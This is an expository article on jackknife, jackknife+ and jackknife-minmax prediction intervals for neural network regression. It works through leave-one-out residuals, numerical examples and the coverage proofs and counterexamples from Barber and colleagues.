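# Jackknife prediction intervals for neural networks: measuring uncertainty on single inputs with leave-one-out residuals

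## Prediction intervals and leave-one-out residuals

A neural network for regression is a function with many adjustable weights that takes an input, such as a description of a town, and returns a number. Training adjusts the weights so that these numbers come close to the known outcomes in a set of examples. For a new input, the network's output does not indicate how far off it may be. A prediction interval provides this information as a range, computed from the training data and the new input, that should contain the unknown outcome with a probability the user has chosen.

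The jackknife is one way to build a prediction interval. It retrains the network once for each training point, leaving that point out, and records how far the retrained network's prediction is from the point's actual outcome. These distances are the leave-one-out residuals, and one of the larger ones serves as the margin of error around a new prediction. The method doesn't require a formula for the noise in the data or access to the network's internals.

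In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) trained small neural networks on data from 200 communities to predict each community's per capita violent crime rate from 99 features, such as median income and family size. They aimed for intervals that would contain the true rate 90% of the time.

### The outcome and the average outcome

When a model predicts a town's crime rate from its profile, a confidence interval is a range for the average rate among all towns with that profile. A prediction interval is a range for the rate in one particular town, and it has to be wider because towns with the same profile still differ from each other.

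Write μ(x) for the average outcome at input x, μ̂(x) for the network's prediction and Y for the actual outcome. The error of the prediction then splits in two:

Y − μ̂(x) = [Y − μ(x)] + [μ(x) − μ̂(x)]

The term Y − μ(x) is noise. More training data will not reduce it, though more informative inputs might. The term μ(x) − μ̂(x) is the error of the fitted model, which comes from too few examples, an unsuitable network or poor training. A prediction interval has to allow for both terms, while a confidence interval for the average μ(x) has to allow only for model error.

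The difference in size is easy to see when there are no inputs and the prediction is the mean of n past outcomes with variance σ². The mean has variance σ²/n. *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation* (Efron and Gong, 1983) gives the expected squared error in predicting one new outcome as (n + 1)/n times σ². With 100 normally distributed outcomes and σ = 1, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 0.2 on either side of the mean, and a 95% prediction interval extends about 1.97. With 10,000 outcomes, the confidence interval shrinks to about 0.02 on either side and the prediction interval to about 1.96. The confidence interval from 100 outcomes, if mistaken for a prediction interval, would contain only about 15% of new outcomes.

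### Coverage, exchangeable data and symmetric training

Suppose the training data are n pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) and the new pair is (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁), with Yₙ₊₁ unknown. The coverage of an interval C is the probability that it contains the new outcome:

coverage = P{Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)}

The user picks α, the allowed miss rate, which sets the target coverage at 1 − α. For example, if α is 0.1, the target is 90%.

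This probability averages over the training set as well as the new point. It is the long-run fraction of intervals that contain the new point's outcome when someone repeatedly draws a training set, builds the interval and draws a new point. Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, similarly argues that the probability attached to a classical interval describes the repetitions, and that after seeing the data, the user has only a degree of confidence in the computed limits. A method with 90% coverage can also cover some kinds of input less often than others. If half of all inputs are easy and half are hard, a method that covers 99% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones has 90% coverage.

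Exchangeability is one of two conditions that come up throughout the theory. Data are exchangeable when their joint distribution does not change if the points are reordered, and independent draws from one distribution are the standard case. The condition matters because it makes each of the n + 1 points, the n training points and the new one, equally likely to be the hardest to predict before anyone looks at the values. Exchangeability is doubtful when the new cases come from a different period than the old ones, as in some criminological studies from around 1970 where the samples for building and checking a predictor were several years apart.

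The other condition is that the training procedure must be symmetric, meaning that its result does not depend on the order of the training points. Ordinary least squares is symmetric, but training a network on its examples in file order is not.

### Why errors on the training data are too small

A neural network's errors on its own training data, |Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)|, are typically smaller than its errors on new points. Training chose the weights to make the training errors small, partly by fitting the noise in the training outcomes, while the outcome of a new point had no influence on the weights. Using the 90th percentile of the training errors as the margin of error around each new prediction would take the least computation, but the resulting intervals would typically be too narrow.

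Statisticians knew long before neural networks that a model's error on its training data tends to be lower than its true error. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traces the idea back to a 1931 educational study in which Larson split a sample at random and measured how much worse a regression did on the part not used to fit it. Efron and Gong call the gap between the true error and the training error "overoptimism". In their simulation of a simple classification rule with two inputs and 14 training points, the training error rate was on average almost ten percentage points too low.

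A network with enough weights can fit its training set perfectly. Every training residual is then zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point, which has no chance of exactly matching a continuous outcome. Barber and colleagues produced this case with linear regression, using 100 training points, between 5 and 200 inputs, and a target coverage of 90%. Once the number of inputs reached 100, the regression passed through every training point, and the intervals from training residuals had zero width and zero coverage. Such a model can still predict well, and this regression has good test error when the inputs far outnumber the training points, but its training residuals no longer carry any information about its accuracy.

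Let μ̂₋ᵢ be the leave-one-out model, obtained by running the same training procedure on all points except the i-th. Its error on the omitted point is the leave-one-out residual |Yᵢ − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)|. If the procedure always fits its training data perfectly, μ̂₋ᵢ will pass through the other n − 1 points but need not pass through the i-th, so the residual still measures prediction error on a point the model was not trained on.

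A very small data set shows the arithmetic. Sawyer (2005), in *Resampling Data*, works with the four observations 1, 2, 3 and 4 and their mean, 2.5. Here the "model" is the mean, and retraining it means averaging the other three numbers. (The last column belongs to the older use of the jackknife, described below.)

| Observation | Mean of the other three | Training residual | Leave-one-out residual | Pseudovalue |
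|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 4 |

For a mean of n numbers, each leave-one-out residual is n/(n − 1) times the training residual, which is 4/3 when n = 4. The training error has variance σ²(1 − 1/n), the error on a new outcome has variance σ²(1 + 1/n), and the leave-one-out error has variance σ²(1 + 1/(n − 1)). So the training errors are too small, and the leave-one-out errors are very slightly too large because each comes from a model with one example fewer. Stone thought the gain in realism justified this small drawback. The correction is modest for a mean, since only one number is fitted to the data, but a network with more weights than training points can have training residuals of zero, so the correction can make up the entire leave-one-out residual.

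Geisser warns that leave-one-out residuals are not independent of each other, because every point helps to fit the models that predict the other points. The residuals also come from n slightly different models, none of which is the full model that makes the new prediction. The difference between models matters little if removing one training point rarely changes the prediction at a new input by much. If predictions do change a lot, the residuals may misstate the full model's error, so the plain jackknife has no coverage guarantee that holds for every training procedure.

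### Two uses of the jackknife

Quenouille introduced the jackknife in 1949 for a different problem, reducing the bias of a statistic, which is the amount by which it is too high or too low on average. In 1956 he observed that this bias can often be written as a power series in 1/n. If a statistic T averages a₀ + a₁/n on n points, it averages a₀ + a₁/(n − 1) on n − 1 points. The average of the n leave-one-out values minus T, all multiplied by n − 1, therefore estimates a₁/n, the leading part of the bias. *A Few Equivalent Perspectives on Jackknife Bias Correction* (2022) sets out this argument. In 1958 Tukey used the same leave-one-out values to measure variability. He treated the pseudovalues nT − (n − 1)T₋ᵢ, where T₋ᵢ is the statistic without point i, as if they were n independent observations, which gives a standard error and a confidence interval for the quantity that T estimates. He also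 named the method after a pocket knife that is handy for many jobs. *An Unbalanced Jackknife* (Miller, 1974) extended the method to regression, deleting one row of data at a time to get a standard error for a function of the coefficients.

The use of leave-one-out errors in prediction developed separately, under the name of cross-validation. Stone credits Mosteller and Tukey with the first clear general statement of the method, in 1968. It sets one case aside, fits the rest, tests on the omitted case, and repeats this for every case, which "squeezes the data almost dry". Mosteller and Tukey noted that refitting every time may take too much computation and that approximating the effect of dropping a case would sometimes be enough. Stone used the average leave-one-out error to choose between predictors and to assess the one chosen. Geisser, who argued that statistics should focus more on observable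 outcomes than on parameters, proposed comparing predictors by the whole distribution of their leave-one-out residuals. Prediction intervals can be built from that distribution, but in 1975 Geisser still thought it unclear how well attempts to derive intervals from such methods worked. These included an early attempt by Butler and Rothman, whose paper on predictive intervals from reuse of the sample appeared in 1980.

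Stone complained as early as 1974 that people confused cross-validation with the jackknife. Both omit points one at a time, he noted, but only the jackknife then computes pseudovalues. Modern usage has blurred the names further. Barber and colleagues call the interval method the jackknife, although early papers mostly called it cross-validation. Theory for the intervals came late. Steinberger and Leeb showed in 2016 and 2018 that the intervals reach the target coverage in large samples when leaving out a point barely changes the prediction. The jackknife+, which Barber and colleagues released as a preprint in 2019 and published in 2021, pairs each residual with the prediction of its own leave-one-out model at the new input. This guarantees coverage, though at a level below the target, for any symmetric procedure on exchangeable data.

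For a neural network the difference between the two uses is a practical one, because both start from the same n retrained networks. Tukey's method would take their predictions at the new input x and compute

standard error = √[ ((n − 1)/n) · Σᵢ (μ̂₋ᵢ(x) − m)² ]

where m is the average of the n predictions. No observed outcome is compared with a prediction anywhere in this formula. It estimates how much the prediction would vary if the network had been trained on another sample, so it leaves out the noise, and it also leaves out any error that all the retrained networks share. Suppose outcomes are very noisy but the network's predictions barely move when a point goes missing. The standard error will be tiny and the leave-one-out residuals large, and only the residuals give a fair idea of how far the next outcome may fall from its prediction.

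The four numbers in the table are a small example of this. Their pseudovalues equal the original observations, as they always do for a mean, and give a standard error of about 0.65, while two of the four leave-one-out residuals are 2. Efron and Stein (1981) proved in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance* that Tukey's variance estimate tends to be too high, but even an overestimate of the variation in the prediction can be far smaller than the noise in the outcome.

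The same confusion can arise with the word "coverage". Sawyer tested Tukey's 95% intervals on 10,000 simulated samples of 20 points and found that they contained the true variance of the distribution about 90% of the time. That figure is the coverage of a fixed parameter, and it doesn't measure how often an interval would contain a twenty-first observation.

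## Building the interval for one input, step by step

Turning leave-one-out residuals into a prediction interval mostly involves sorting. The jackknife, the jackknife+ and the more conservative jackknife-minmax all use the same n residuals but combine them with different predictions at the new input. Barber and colleagues introduced the jackknife+ and the jackknife-minmax in the same paper.

### The procedure

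1. Train the leave-one-out model μ̂₋ᵢ for each training point i.
2. Compute the residual Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)| and store it under the same index i as its model.
3. For the jackknife, also train the full model μ̂ on all n points.
4. At the new input x, compute μ̂(x) for the jackknife, or all n predictions μ̂₋ᵢ(x) for the jackknife+ and the minmax.
5. Combine the predictions with the residuals, sort the results and read off the two ends of the interval.

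Steps 1 to 3 happen once, while steps 4 and 5 repeat for every new input. A jackknife user can delete the leave-one-out networks after step 2, because the method needs only their residuals, but the jackknife+ and the minmax need all n networks for every new input.

Two ranks determine which sorted values count:

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and ℓ = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number, and ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Write q⁺{vᵢ} for the k-th smallest of the values v₁, …, vₙ, and q⁻{vᵢ} for the ℓ-th smallest. The ranks k and ℓ always add up to n + 1, so q⁻ is as far from the bottom of the sorted list as q⁺ is from the top. The three intervals are:

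Jackknife: μ̂(x) ± q⁺{Rᵢ}

Jackknife+: from q⁻{μ̂₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ} to q⁺{μ̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ}

Jackknife-minmax: from minᵢ μ̂₋ᵢ(x) − q⁺{Rᵢ} to maxᵢ μ̂₋ᵢ(x) + q⁺{Rᵢ}

The first two intervals have similar formulas. The jackknife interval can also be written as running from q⁻{μ̂(x) − Rᵢ} to q⁺{μ̂(x) + Rᵢ}, since adding the same number to every residual does not change their order. The jackknife+ replaces the single prediction μ̂(x) with the n predictions μ̂₋ᵢ(x), each paired with its own residual. These definitions are still standard. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) describes the jackknife in the same steps, and *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) uses the same formulas for the other two methods.

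### A worked example with nine training points

Suppose there are nine training points and the target coverage is 80%, so α = 0.2. Nine points are far too few for a real network, but they keep the sorting short. Here (1 − α)(n + 1) = 8 and α(n + 1) = 2, so the 8th smallest upper value and the 2nd smallest lower value set the ends of the interval. The nine leave-one-out residuals, which happen to be in order already, are

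0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 3.2

The 8th smallest is 1.9. If the full network predicts 10.0 at the new input, the jackknife interval is 10.0 ± 1.9, or [8.1, 11.9].

At an easy input, all nine leave-one-out models predict 10.0 as well. The three smallest of the nine lower values, 10.0 − Rᵢ, are 6.8, 8.1 and 8.6, so the 2nd smallest is 8.1. The three largest of the nine upper values, 10.0 + Rᵢ, are 11.4, 11.9 and 13.2, so the 8th smallest is 11.9. The jackknife+ interval is therefore also [8.1, 11.9]. The minmax interval is the same because the smallest and largest predictions are both 10.0.

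At a hard input, the full network again predicts 10.0, but the nine leave-one-out models disagree:

| Omitted point | Residual | Prediction at the hard input | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 12.3 |
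| 7 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 12.0 | 10.1 | 13.9 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 12.7 |

The next step is to sort the last two columns separately:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower values | 6.3 | **7.9** | 8.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Upper values | 9.9 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 12.3 | **12.7** | 13.9 |

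The jackknife+ interval is [7.9, 12.7]. For the minmax, the smallest prediction is 8.9 and the largest is 12.0, so the interval runs from 8.9 − 1.9 = 7.0 to 12.0 + 1.9 = 13.9.

| Method | Easy input | Hard input | Width at the hard input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackknife | [8.1, 11.9] | [8.1, 11.9] | 3.8 |
| Jackknife+ | [8.1, 11.9] | [7.9, 12.7] | 4.8 |
| Jackknife-minmax | [8.1, 11.9] | [7.0, 13.9] | 6.9 |

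The jackknife interval has the same width at every input because its half-width depends only on the residuals. The other two intervals are wider at this input because the leave-one-out models disagree. If the models agreed but the outcomes there were unusually noisy, all three methods would still give [8.1, 11.9].

The jackknife+ must pair each residual with the prediction from the same model. Its lower end comes from model 5, which has a middling residual of 1.0 but the lowest prediction. Its upper end comes from model 9, which has a fairly low prediction but the largest residual. Pairing them differently, for example by sorting the residuals first, would generally give a different interval, and the theory would not apply to it. The minmax needs no pairing, because it adds the same 1.9 to the highest prediction and subtracts it from the lowest.

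The minmax interval always contains the jackknife+ interval. Replacing every prediction in the table with the lowest one, 8.9, can only reduce the lower values, and the 2nd smallest of the reduced values is the minmax lower end, 8.9 − 1.9 = 7.0. The same reasoning applies to the upper end, using the highest prediction. But the minmax interval may not contain the jackknife interval, because the full model's prediction could lie outside the range of the leave-one-out predictions.

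Each row of the table also defines a small interval, from the lower value to the upper value. An outcome outside the jackknife+ interval lies outside at least eight of these nine small intervals. For example, 13.0 lies only in the one from model 8, and 7.0 only in the one from model 9. A closely related method, cross-conformal prediction, uses this count to define its prediction set. In its leave-one-out form, and without the random tie-breaking that some versions add, it keeps every outcome that lies outside fewer than (1 − α)(n + 1) of the small intervals. In the example, it keeps every outcome inside at least two of them, which again gives the range from 7.9 to 12.7. In general, the cross-conformal set can have gaps, and the jackknife+ interval always contains it.

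### Why the count uses n + 1

The formulas use n + 1 because they count the new point's error along with the n recorded residuals, which makes ten errors in the example. If the ten errors are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It is no larger than the 8th smallest of the nine recorded residuals exactly when its rank among all ten is at most 8, which has probability 8/10. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove the general form of this step, which they call the "replacement lemma", in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

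For n recorded errors, the same argument gives a probability of k/(n + 1), and ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ is the smallest k that makes this at least 1 − α. Without the correction, k would be ⌈(1 − α)n⌉. With nine points and α = 0.2, both rules pick the 8th smallest value. With ten points, the uncorrected rule still picks the 8th, for a probability of 8/11, or about 73%, while the corrected rule picks the 9th, for 9/11, or about 82%. Barber and colleagues note that the version with n is probably more common for the jackknife, and that the difference is negligible when n is large.

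The argument is exact if one model, trained on other data, produces all n + 1 errors. The jackknife's errors come from different models, so the correction alone does not guarantee its coverage, and the guarantees for the jackknife+ and the minmax need a further argument.

If α is below 1/(n + 1), the rank k is n + 1, but the list has only n entries. For example, with nine training points and a 95% target, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. By convention, the missing entry is +∞. The lower rank ℓ is then zero and the lower end is −∞, so the interval is the whole number line for all three methods at every input.

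An infinite interval is the correct result here, because nine errors are too few to guarantee 95% coverage with a finite one. The new error has a one in ten chance of being the largest of the ten, and the nine recorded errors put no limit on how large it would then be. Using the largest recorded residual as the half-width would cover the new error with probability 9/10, short of the 95% target. A finite interval needs at least 9 training points for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

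At these minimum sizes, the most extreme values set the ends of the interval. Raising the target in the example from 80% to 90% changes the ranks to 1 and 9. The jackknife interval grows to 10.0 ± 3.2 because of a single large residual, and the jackknife+ interval at the hard input grows to [6.3, 13.9]. Larger training sets make the interval less dependent on single points. With 200 training points and a 90% target, as in Barber and colleagues' experiment on crime rates, the jackknife half-width is the 181st smallest residual, and the 19 larger residuals don't affect it.

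Not all descriptions of the jackknife+ use α in the same way. Meila's course handout *Lecture Notes VI* (2025) uses α/2 at each end, with n in place of n + 1, and gives the guaranteed coverage as 1 − α. Barber and colleagues use α at each end and guarantee only 1 − 2α. Apart from the change from n + 1 to n, Meila's interval is therefore the original one with α halved. In the example, halving α would widen the interval from [7.9, 12.7] to [6.3, 13.9], so two programs labeled as computing an 80% jackknife+ interval could return quite different intervals.

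### Where the interval sits relative to the prediction

A jackknife interval is always centred on the full model's prediction, so when the full model is the network in use, the user can conveniently report its prediction with a margin of error, such as 10.0 ± 1.9. The jackknife+ interval at the hard input, by contrast, extends 2.1 below the full model's prediction and 2.7 above it. The jackknife+ formula does not use the full model. If the full model had predicted 13.0 at the hard input, the jackknife+ interval would still be [7.9, 12.7], which does not contain that prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues confirm that this can happen in extreme cases.

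When α is at most 1/2, the jackknife+ interval must contain the median of the leave-one-out predictions. Residuals are never negative, so each upper value is at least as large as its model's prediction. In the example, the 8th smallest upper value (12.7) is therefore at least as large as the 8th smallest prediction (11.2), which is at least as large as the median (10.0). By the same reasoning, the lower end is at or below the median. If α is greater than 1/2, the lower end can be above the upper end, and Angelopoulos and colleagues then define the interval as empty.

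Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest thinking of the median as the prediction of an ensemble, a group of models that together produce one answer. A user who wants the prediction and the interval to match could report this median instead of the full model's output. The two would differ little at most inputs if training is stable. A large gap between them at an input is a sign that leaving out a single point changes the network's prediction there considerably.

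### Skewed outcomes

Because Rᵢ is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a prediction was too high or too low. This is reasonable if both kinds of error have about the same distribution. It works less well for outcomes such as the number of comments on a blog post, because a few posts attract far more comments than predicted and no post can have fewer than zero.

The asymmetric version keeps the sign of each error. Let Dᵢ = Yᵢ − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ), and split the allowed miss rate into a part α₋ for outcomes below the interval and a part α₊ for outcomes above it, with α₋ + α₊ = α. There is now a single list to sort, consisting of the n values μ̂₋ᵢ(x) + Dᵢ. The interval runs

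from the ⌊α₋(n + 1)⌋-th smallest to the ⌈(1 − α₊)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the values μ̂₋ᵢ(x) + Dᵢ

Replacing μ̂₋ᵢ(x) with μ̂(x) gives the asymmetric jackknife. Barber and colleagues show that their coverage guarantees carry over to the asymmetric versions. In *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026) apply the method to fast approximations of slow computer simulations and set both parts to α/2. They note that an unequal split is possible, but choosing it would depend on the distribution of the residuals and need manual tuning.

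Suppose the signed errors in the example are −0.3, −0.5, +0.6, −0.8, −1.0, +1.1, +1.4, +1.9 and +3.2, so the largest errors all occur where the outcome exceeded the prediction. With α₋ = α₊ = 0.1, the 1st and 9th smallest values set the endpoints. At the easy input, the interval is [9.0, 13.2], which extends 1.0 below the prediction and 3.2 above it, whereas the symmetric interval was [8.1, 11.9]. At the hard input, the asymmetric jackknife+ gives [7.9, 13.9].

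Splitting α requires a larger training set, because each part has to be at least 1/(n + 1) for its end of the interval to be finite. With an equal split, a 90% interval needs at least 19 training points instead of 9. The asymmetric interval need not contain the median leave-one-out prediction. If every outcome had been at least 0.5 above its leave-one-out prediction, the whole interval at the easy input would lie above 10.5. This can be an advantage, because the interval should be higher when predictions are consistently too low.

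Another option is to transform the outcome before training. Barber and colleagues trained their models to predict log(1 + Y), where Y was either the number of blog comments or a score of medical service use, and then built symmetric intervals on the log scale. Undoing the transformation at both ends gives an interval for Y with the same coverage, because the logarithm preserves order. An interval from 1 to 3 on the log scale, centred on 2, becomes one from about 1.7 to 19.1 comments around a prediction of 6.4.

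### Labels instead of numbers

In classification, the outcome is a label such as "cat" or "dog", and there is no distance between the true label and the predicted one. A score replaces the absolute error. It measures how poorly a label fits the network's output for a given input, usually based on the probabilities the network assigns to the labels. The result is a set of labels instead of an interval.

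*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) adapts the jackknife+ to classification. For each candidate label y at the new input x, every leave-one-out model μ̂₋ᵢ scores both the omitted point with its true label and x with the label y. The label y stays in the prediction set if the omitted point has the lower score in fewer than (1 − α)(n + 1) of the n comparisons. With nine training points and α = 0.2, the limit is seven comparisons. For numerical outcomes with absolute error as the score, this rule is the same as counting the small intervals in the nine-point example. The minmax version compares each omitted point's score with the lowest score that any of the n models gives to x with the label y.

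The simplest score is one minus the probability of the label. Suppose all nine leave-one-out models assign a new image the probabilities 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the 8th smallest score among the omitted points is 0.75. The three labels have scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so the set contains cat and dog. This score applies the same cutoff to easy and hard inputs, a weakness that Romano and colleagues point out. Here the cutoff keeps only labels with a probability of at least 0.25, so an image with ten equally likely labels would get an empty set when it should get a large one.

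Romano and colleagues instead add up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the candidate, which gives 0.6 for cat, 0.9 for dog and 1.0 for fox. Their full method counts only a random fraction of the candidate's own probability, which keeps the sets from being larger than necessary. With this score, an image with ten equally likely labels gets a large set because the sum rises slowly. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (Boman, 2026) reviews other scores, including a margin score, which is the highest probability among the other labels minus the candidate's own.

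## When the intervals cover as often as they claim

The rank argument behind the n + 1 correction does not settle the coverage of the jackknife methods, because they use errors from many models. Barber and colleagues proved a coverage guarantee for the jackknife+ and a stronger one for the minmax, and showed that none is possible for the plain jackknife. Both guarantees require exchangeable data and a symmetric training procedure, but they hold for any sample size, any noise distribution, and even an inaccurate model.

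| Method | Guaranteed coverage | Guarantee at α = 0.1 | α for a guarantee of 90% | Training points needed at that α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackknife | none | none | – | – |
| Jackknife+ | 1 − 2α | 80% | 0.05 | 19 |
| Jackknife-minmax | 1 − α | 90% | 0.1 | 9 |

To guarantee 90% coverage, the jackknife+ needs α = 0.05, and therefore at least 19 training points for a finite interval. With 200 training points, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the lower end of the interval from the 20th smallest lower value to the 10th, and the upper end from the 181st smallest upper value to the 191st. In experiments, the jackknife+ usually covers close to 1 − α of new outcomes, so a user who sets α = 0.05 to guarantee 90% will typically get about 95% coverage and wider intervals than 90% coverage needs. These coverage figures are averages over training sets, and the intervals from one training set may cover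 less often.

### The proof for the jackknife+

The plain jackknife compares the new point's error under the full model with residuals from the leave-one-out models. The jackknife+ in effect compares each residual Rᵢ with the new point's error under the same model μ̂₋ᵢ, which was trained on neither point. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the two errors are exchangeable, so each comparison is fair. The proof combines n such comparisons by treating the data as a tournament among all n + 1 points, including the new one.

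1. **Compare every pair.** For each pair of points, imagine training a model on the other n − 1 points and using it to predict both. The point with the larger error wins, and if the errors are equal, neither wins. Nobody has to train all these models, because the proof only needs them to exist. When one of the two points is the new one, the model is the leave-one-out model μ̂₋ᵢ.

2. **Translate a miss into wins.** An outcome outside the jackknife+ interval lies outside at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the small intervals μ̂₋ᵢ(x) ± Rᵢ. Lying outside the i-th small interval means that the new point has a larger error than point i under μ̂₋ᵢ. The new point therefore wins at least (1 − α)(n + 1) comparisons. Barber and colleagues call any point with that many wins "strange".

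3. **Bound the number of strange points.** Each point takes part in n comparisons, so a strange point fails to win at most n − (1 − α)(n + 1) = α(n + 1) − 1 of them. Suppose there are s strange points. They form s(s − 1)/2 pairs, and in every pair at least one point fails to win. Hence s(s − 1)/2 ≤ s[α(n + 1) − 1], which gives s ≤ 2α(n + 1) − 1.

4. **Use exchangeability.** Reordering the points does not change their joint distribution, and a symmetric procedure produces the same models in any order. Each of the n + 1 points is therefore equally likely to be strange. The probability that the new point is strange is the expected number of strange points divided by n + 1, which is less than 2α.

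In the earlier example with nine training points and α = 0.2, the tournament has ten points, and a strange point wins at least eight of its nine comparisons. Four strange points would form six pairs, and at least one point in each pair would fail to win. But each strange point can fail to win at most one comparison, which allows only four failures. At most three of the ten points can therefore be strange, so the interval misses with probability at most 30%. The general statement gives a bound of 40%, and the difference, 1/(n + 1), shrinks toward zero as n grows.

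The proof depends only on which of two errors is larger, so it needs no condition on the noise. It also covers the leave-one-out form of cross-conformal prediction, whose set lies inside the jackknife+ interval, because an outcome outside that set already wins enough comparisons to be strange.

### Where the factor of 2 comes from

If one model produced all the errors, the points would have a single ranking from easiest to hardest. Only the top two of ten points could win eight or more comparisons, and the miss rate would be at most α. In the tournament, a point's error depends on its opponent, because each pair has its own model. Point A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. If all three also beat the other seven points, each has eight wins, so three points are strange instead of two.

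Larger cycles bring the ratio closer to 2. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with ten points and α = 0.4, where a point is strange if it has at least six wins. Seven of the points form a circle in which each beats the next three, and each also beats the three points outside the circle. All seven therefore have six wins and are strange, while a single ranking would allow only four strange points.

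The minmax method rules out such cycles by making it harder to win. Point i now beats point j only if i's smallest error, over all the models that omit it and one other point, is larger than j's error under the model that omits both i and j. A new outcome outside the minmax interval still has at least (1 − α)(n + 1) wins under this rule. The strange point whose smallest error is lowest cannot beat any other strange point, since all of the other point's errors are at least that large. Its wins are therefore all against points that are not strange, so there are at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of those. This leaves at most α(n + 1) strange points, and exchangeability gives a miss rate of at most α.

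The price is a wider interval. In Barber and colleagues' experiments, the minmax was generally too conservative, with coverage above the target.

### Procedures that reach the worst case

A simple training procedure gives the jackknife zero coverage. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the procedure uses only the number of training points, predicting 0 everywhere if that number is even and 1 if it is odd. Suppose the dataset has n points, n is odd, and every outcome is 0. Each leave-one-out model trains on n − 1 points, an even number, so it correctly predicts 0 and every residual is zero. The full model predicts 1, so the jackknife interval is the single point 1 and never contains the outcome.

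The example in Barber and colleagues' proof works for any number of training points, n. All true outcomes are again 0. The procedure predicts 0 at any input in its training set and n at any other input, so its error at new inputs is always larger with n points than with n − 1. With nine training points, each leave-one-out model predicts 8 at the omitted point, so the residuals are all 8. The full model predicts 9 at a new input, so the jackknife interval is [1, 17], which misses the outcome. The leave-one-out models predict 8 at the new input, so the jackknife+ interval is [0, 16], which includes the outcome at its lower endpoint.

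Both procedures are artificial, but they show that the jackknife assumes the full model is about as accurate as the models trained on n − 1 points. Its residuals measure only the accuracy of those models, and the method does not check the assumption.

A harder construction shows that the factor of 2 for the jackknife+ cannot be removed. Each input is labeled hard with probability just under 2α and easy otherwise. It also has a random sign, +1 or −1, and a random number c between −1 and 1. The outcome is 0 at easy inputs and a large number τ at hard ones. The trained model predicts 0 at easy inputs and, at hard ones, τc times the product of all the signs in the training set. Leaving out a point with sign −1 therefore flips the sign of every prediction at a hard input.

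A new hard point with number c has error τ(1 − c) under about half of the leave-one-out models and τ(1 + c) under the others. If c is high, its error is smaller than the hard training point's in most comparisons under the first kind of model and larger in most under the second. If c is low, the reverse is true. Either way, its error is larger than those of about half of the hard training points and all the easy ones, whose errors are zero. This gives a count of about (1 − 2α)n + αn = (1 − α)n, and keeping the share of hard points slightly below 2α raises it above the threshold. Nearly every hard point is therefore strange, and the interval misses almost 2α of all new outcomes.

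Barber and colleagues prove that the coverage in this construction is at most 1 − 2α + 6√(log n / n). With α = 0.1, this upper limit drops below the 90% target only when n exceeds about 38,000, though they note that a more careful construction would reduce the constant 6. The example settles the mathematical question, but it relies on a model whose predictions reverse when one point is removed, so it gives no reason to expect coverage near 80% from an ordinary regression method.

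### Stability when one point is removed

The counterexamples all rely on predictions that change sharply with the training set. Ruling this out gives both the jackknife and the jackknife+ coverage near the target. Barber and colleagues define two kinds of stability, each with a tolerance ε and a failure probability ν. A procedure has out-of-sample stability if, for a new input Xₙ₊₁,

P{ |μ̂(Xₙ₊₁) − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xₙ₊₁)| ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − ν

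It has in-sample stability if the same holds at the input of the omitted point:

P{ |μ̂(Xᵢ) − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)| ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − ν

The probabilities average over training sets and new points, so stability is a property of a procedure, a data distribution and a sample size together. It also differs from accuracy, since a procedure that always predicts 7 is perfectly stable even when its predictions are wrong.

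In-sample stability is much harder to achieve, because the full model was trained on point i and the leave-one-out model was not. For a network that fits its training data perfectly, μ̂(Xᵢ) equals Yᵢ, so the in-sample change is the leave-one-out residual. Such a network has in-sample stability only if ε is as large as its typical prediction error. It may still have out-of-sample stability, since one training point out of many may have little effect on predictions at other points. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, has both kinds of stability.

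The jackknife needs only out-of-sample stability. If we widen its interval by ε at each end, its coverage is at least

1 − α − 2√ν

and if we widen the jackknife+ interval by 2ε at each end, its coverage is at least

1 − α − 4√ν

The different amounts of widening come from the way the definition is set up and do not mean that the jackknife+ is less reliable.

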